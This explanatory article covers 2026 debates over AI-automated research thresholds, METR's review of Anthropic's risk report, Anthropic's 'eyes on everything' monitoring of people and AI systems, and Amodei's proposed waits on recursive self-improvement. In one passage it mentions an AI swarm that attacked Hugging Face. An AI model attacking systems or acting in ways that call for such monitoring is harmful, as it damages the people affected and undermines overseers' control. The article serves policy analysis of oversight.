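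A company that moves twice as fast as before may meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical definition. OpenAI's High threshold concerns uplift rather than acceleration. Only OpenAI's Critical threshold explicitly requires a halt.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic says it has. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have said the same about theirs.

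Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

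On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in a new filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", because current models alone didn't establish it. The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's direction.

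Relying on expectations makes sense. METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3, so no measurement could show whether the company was above or below 2, and waiting for a clear answer would defeat the purpose of an early warning. But Anthropic had METR redact its forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't judge the decision.

The declaration also doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company plans for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

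### What companies could disclose

Sarma and colleagues found that nobody in the industry systematically reports how much of AI research is automated, how much computation goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The last figure would allow a direct check of METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. The RAND team offers policy options intended to work whether progress speeds up or slows down. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has also called for the government to get reports on how much of the development loop companies have automated.

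Such figures would give little away, since a competitor can't copy a method just from hearing that AI directs 40% of a company's experiments.

### A speed limit on the loop

Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September 2026 and linked it to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

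In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a general duty to pace progress, and the fifth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

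Such a wait limits how short the generation time can get, and the most explosive kind of growth requires that time to shrink towards zero. If a new model normally arrives every 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 16%. If models arrived every 14 days, the same wait could double it. In both cases, the real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model.

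Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own frontier models, with an exemption for safety research. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

### Too little, too much, or too convenient

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait is almost worthless. Even if a dangerous level of capability is six generations away once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, six such waits would total at most 84 days. The proposed legal wait would bring the total to 360 to 540 days, which barely reaches the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström thinks companies should stop altogether. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a pause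 because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and deprive the world of great benefits.

Others object to slowing down at all. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it, The Indian Express reports. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to his plan. A total delay of 360 to 540 days could use up that lead unless China slowed down too, and Amodei admits that compliance would be hard to verify.

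A different complaint is that the rules would suit Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, argues that the company would benefit from regulation that relies on evaluators close to it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, says that incumbents would write the rules and that Amodei has no plan for overseeing the regulator. Whether a speed limit would work doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, and a wait that applies only to the most capable models would not delay a small company until it builds one. But the choice of evaluators matters, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid offending it. A law would therefore need to guarantee access and let someone other than the company choose who gets it.
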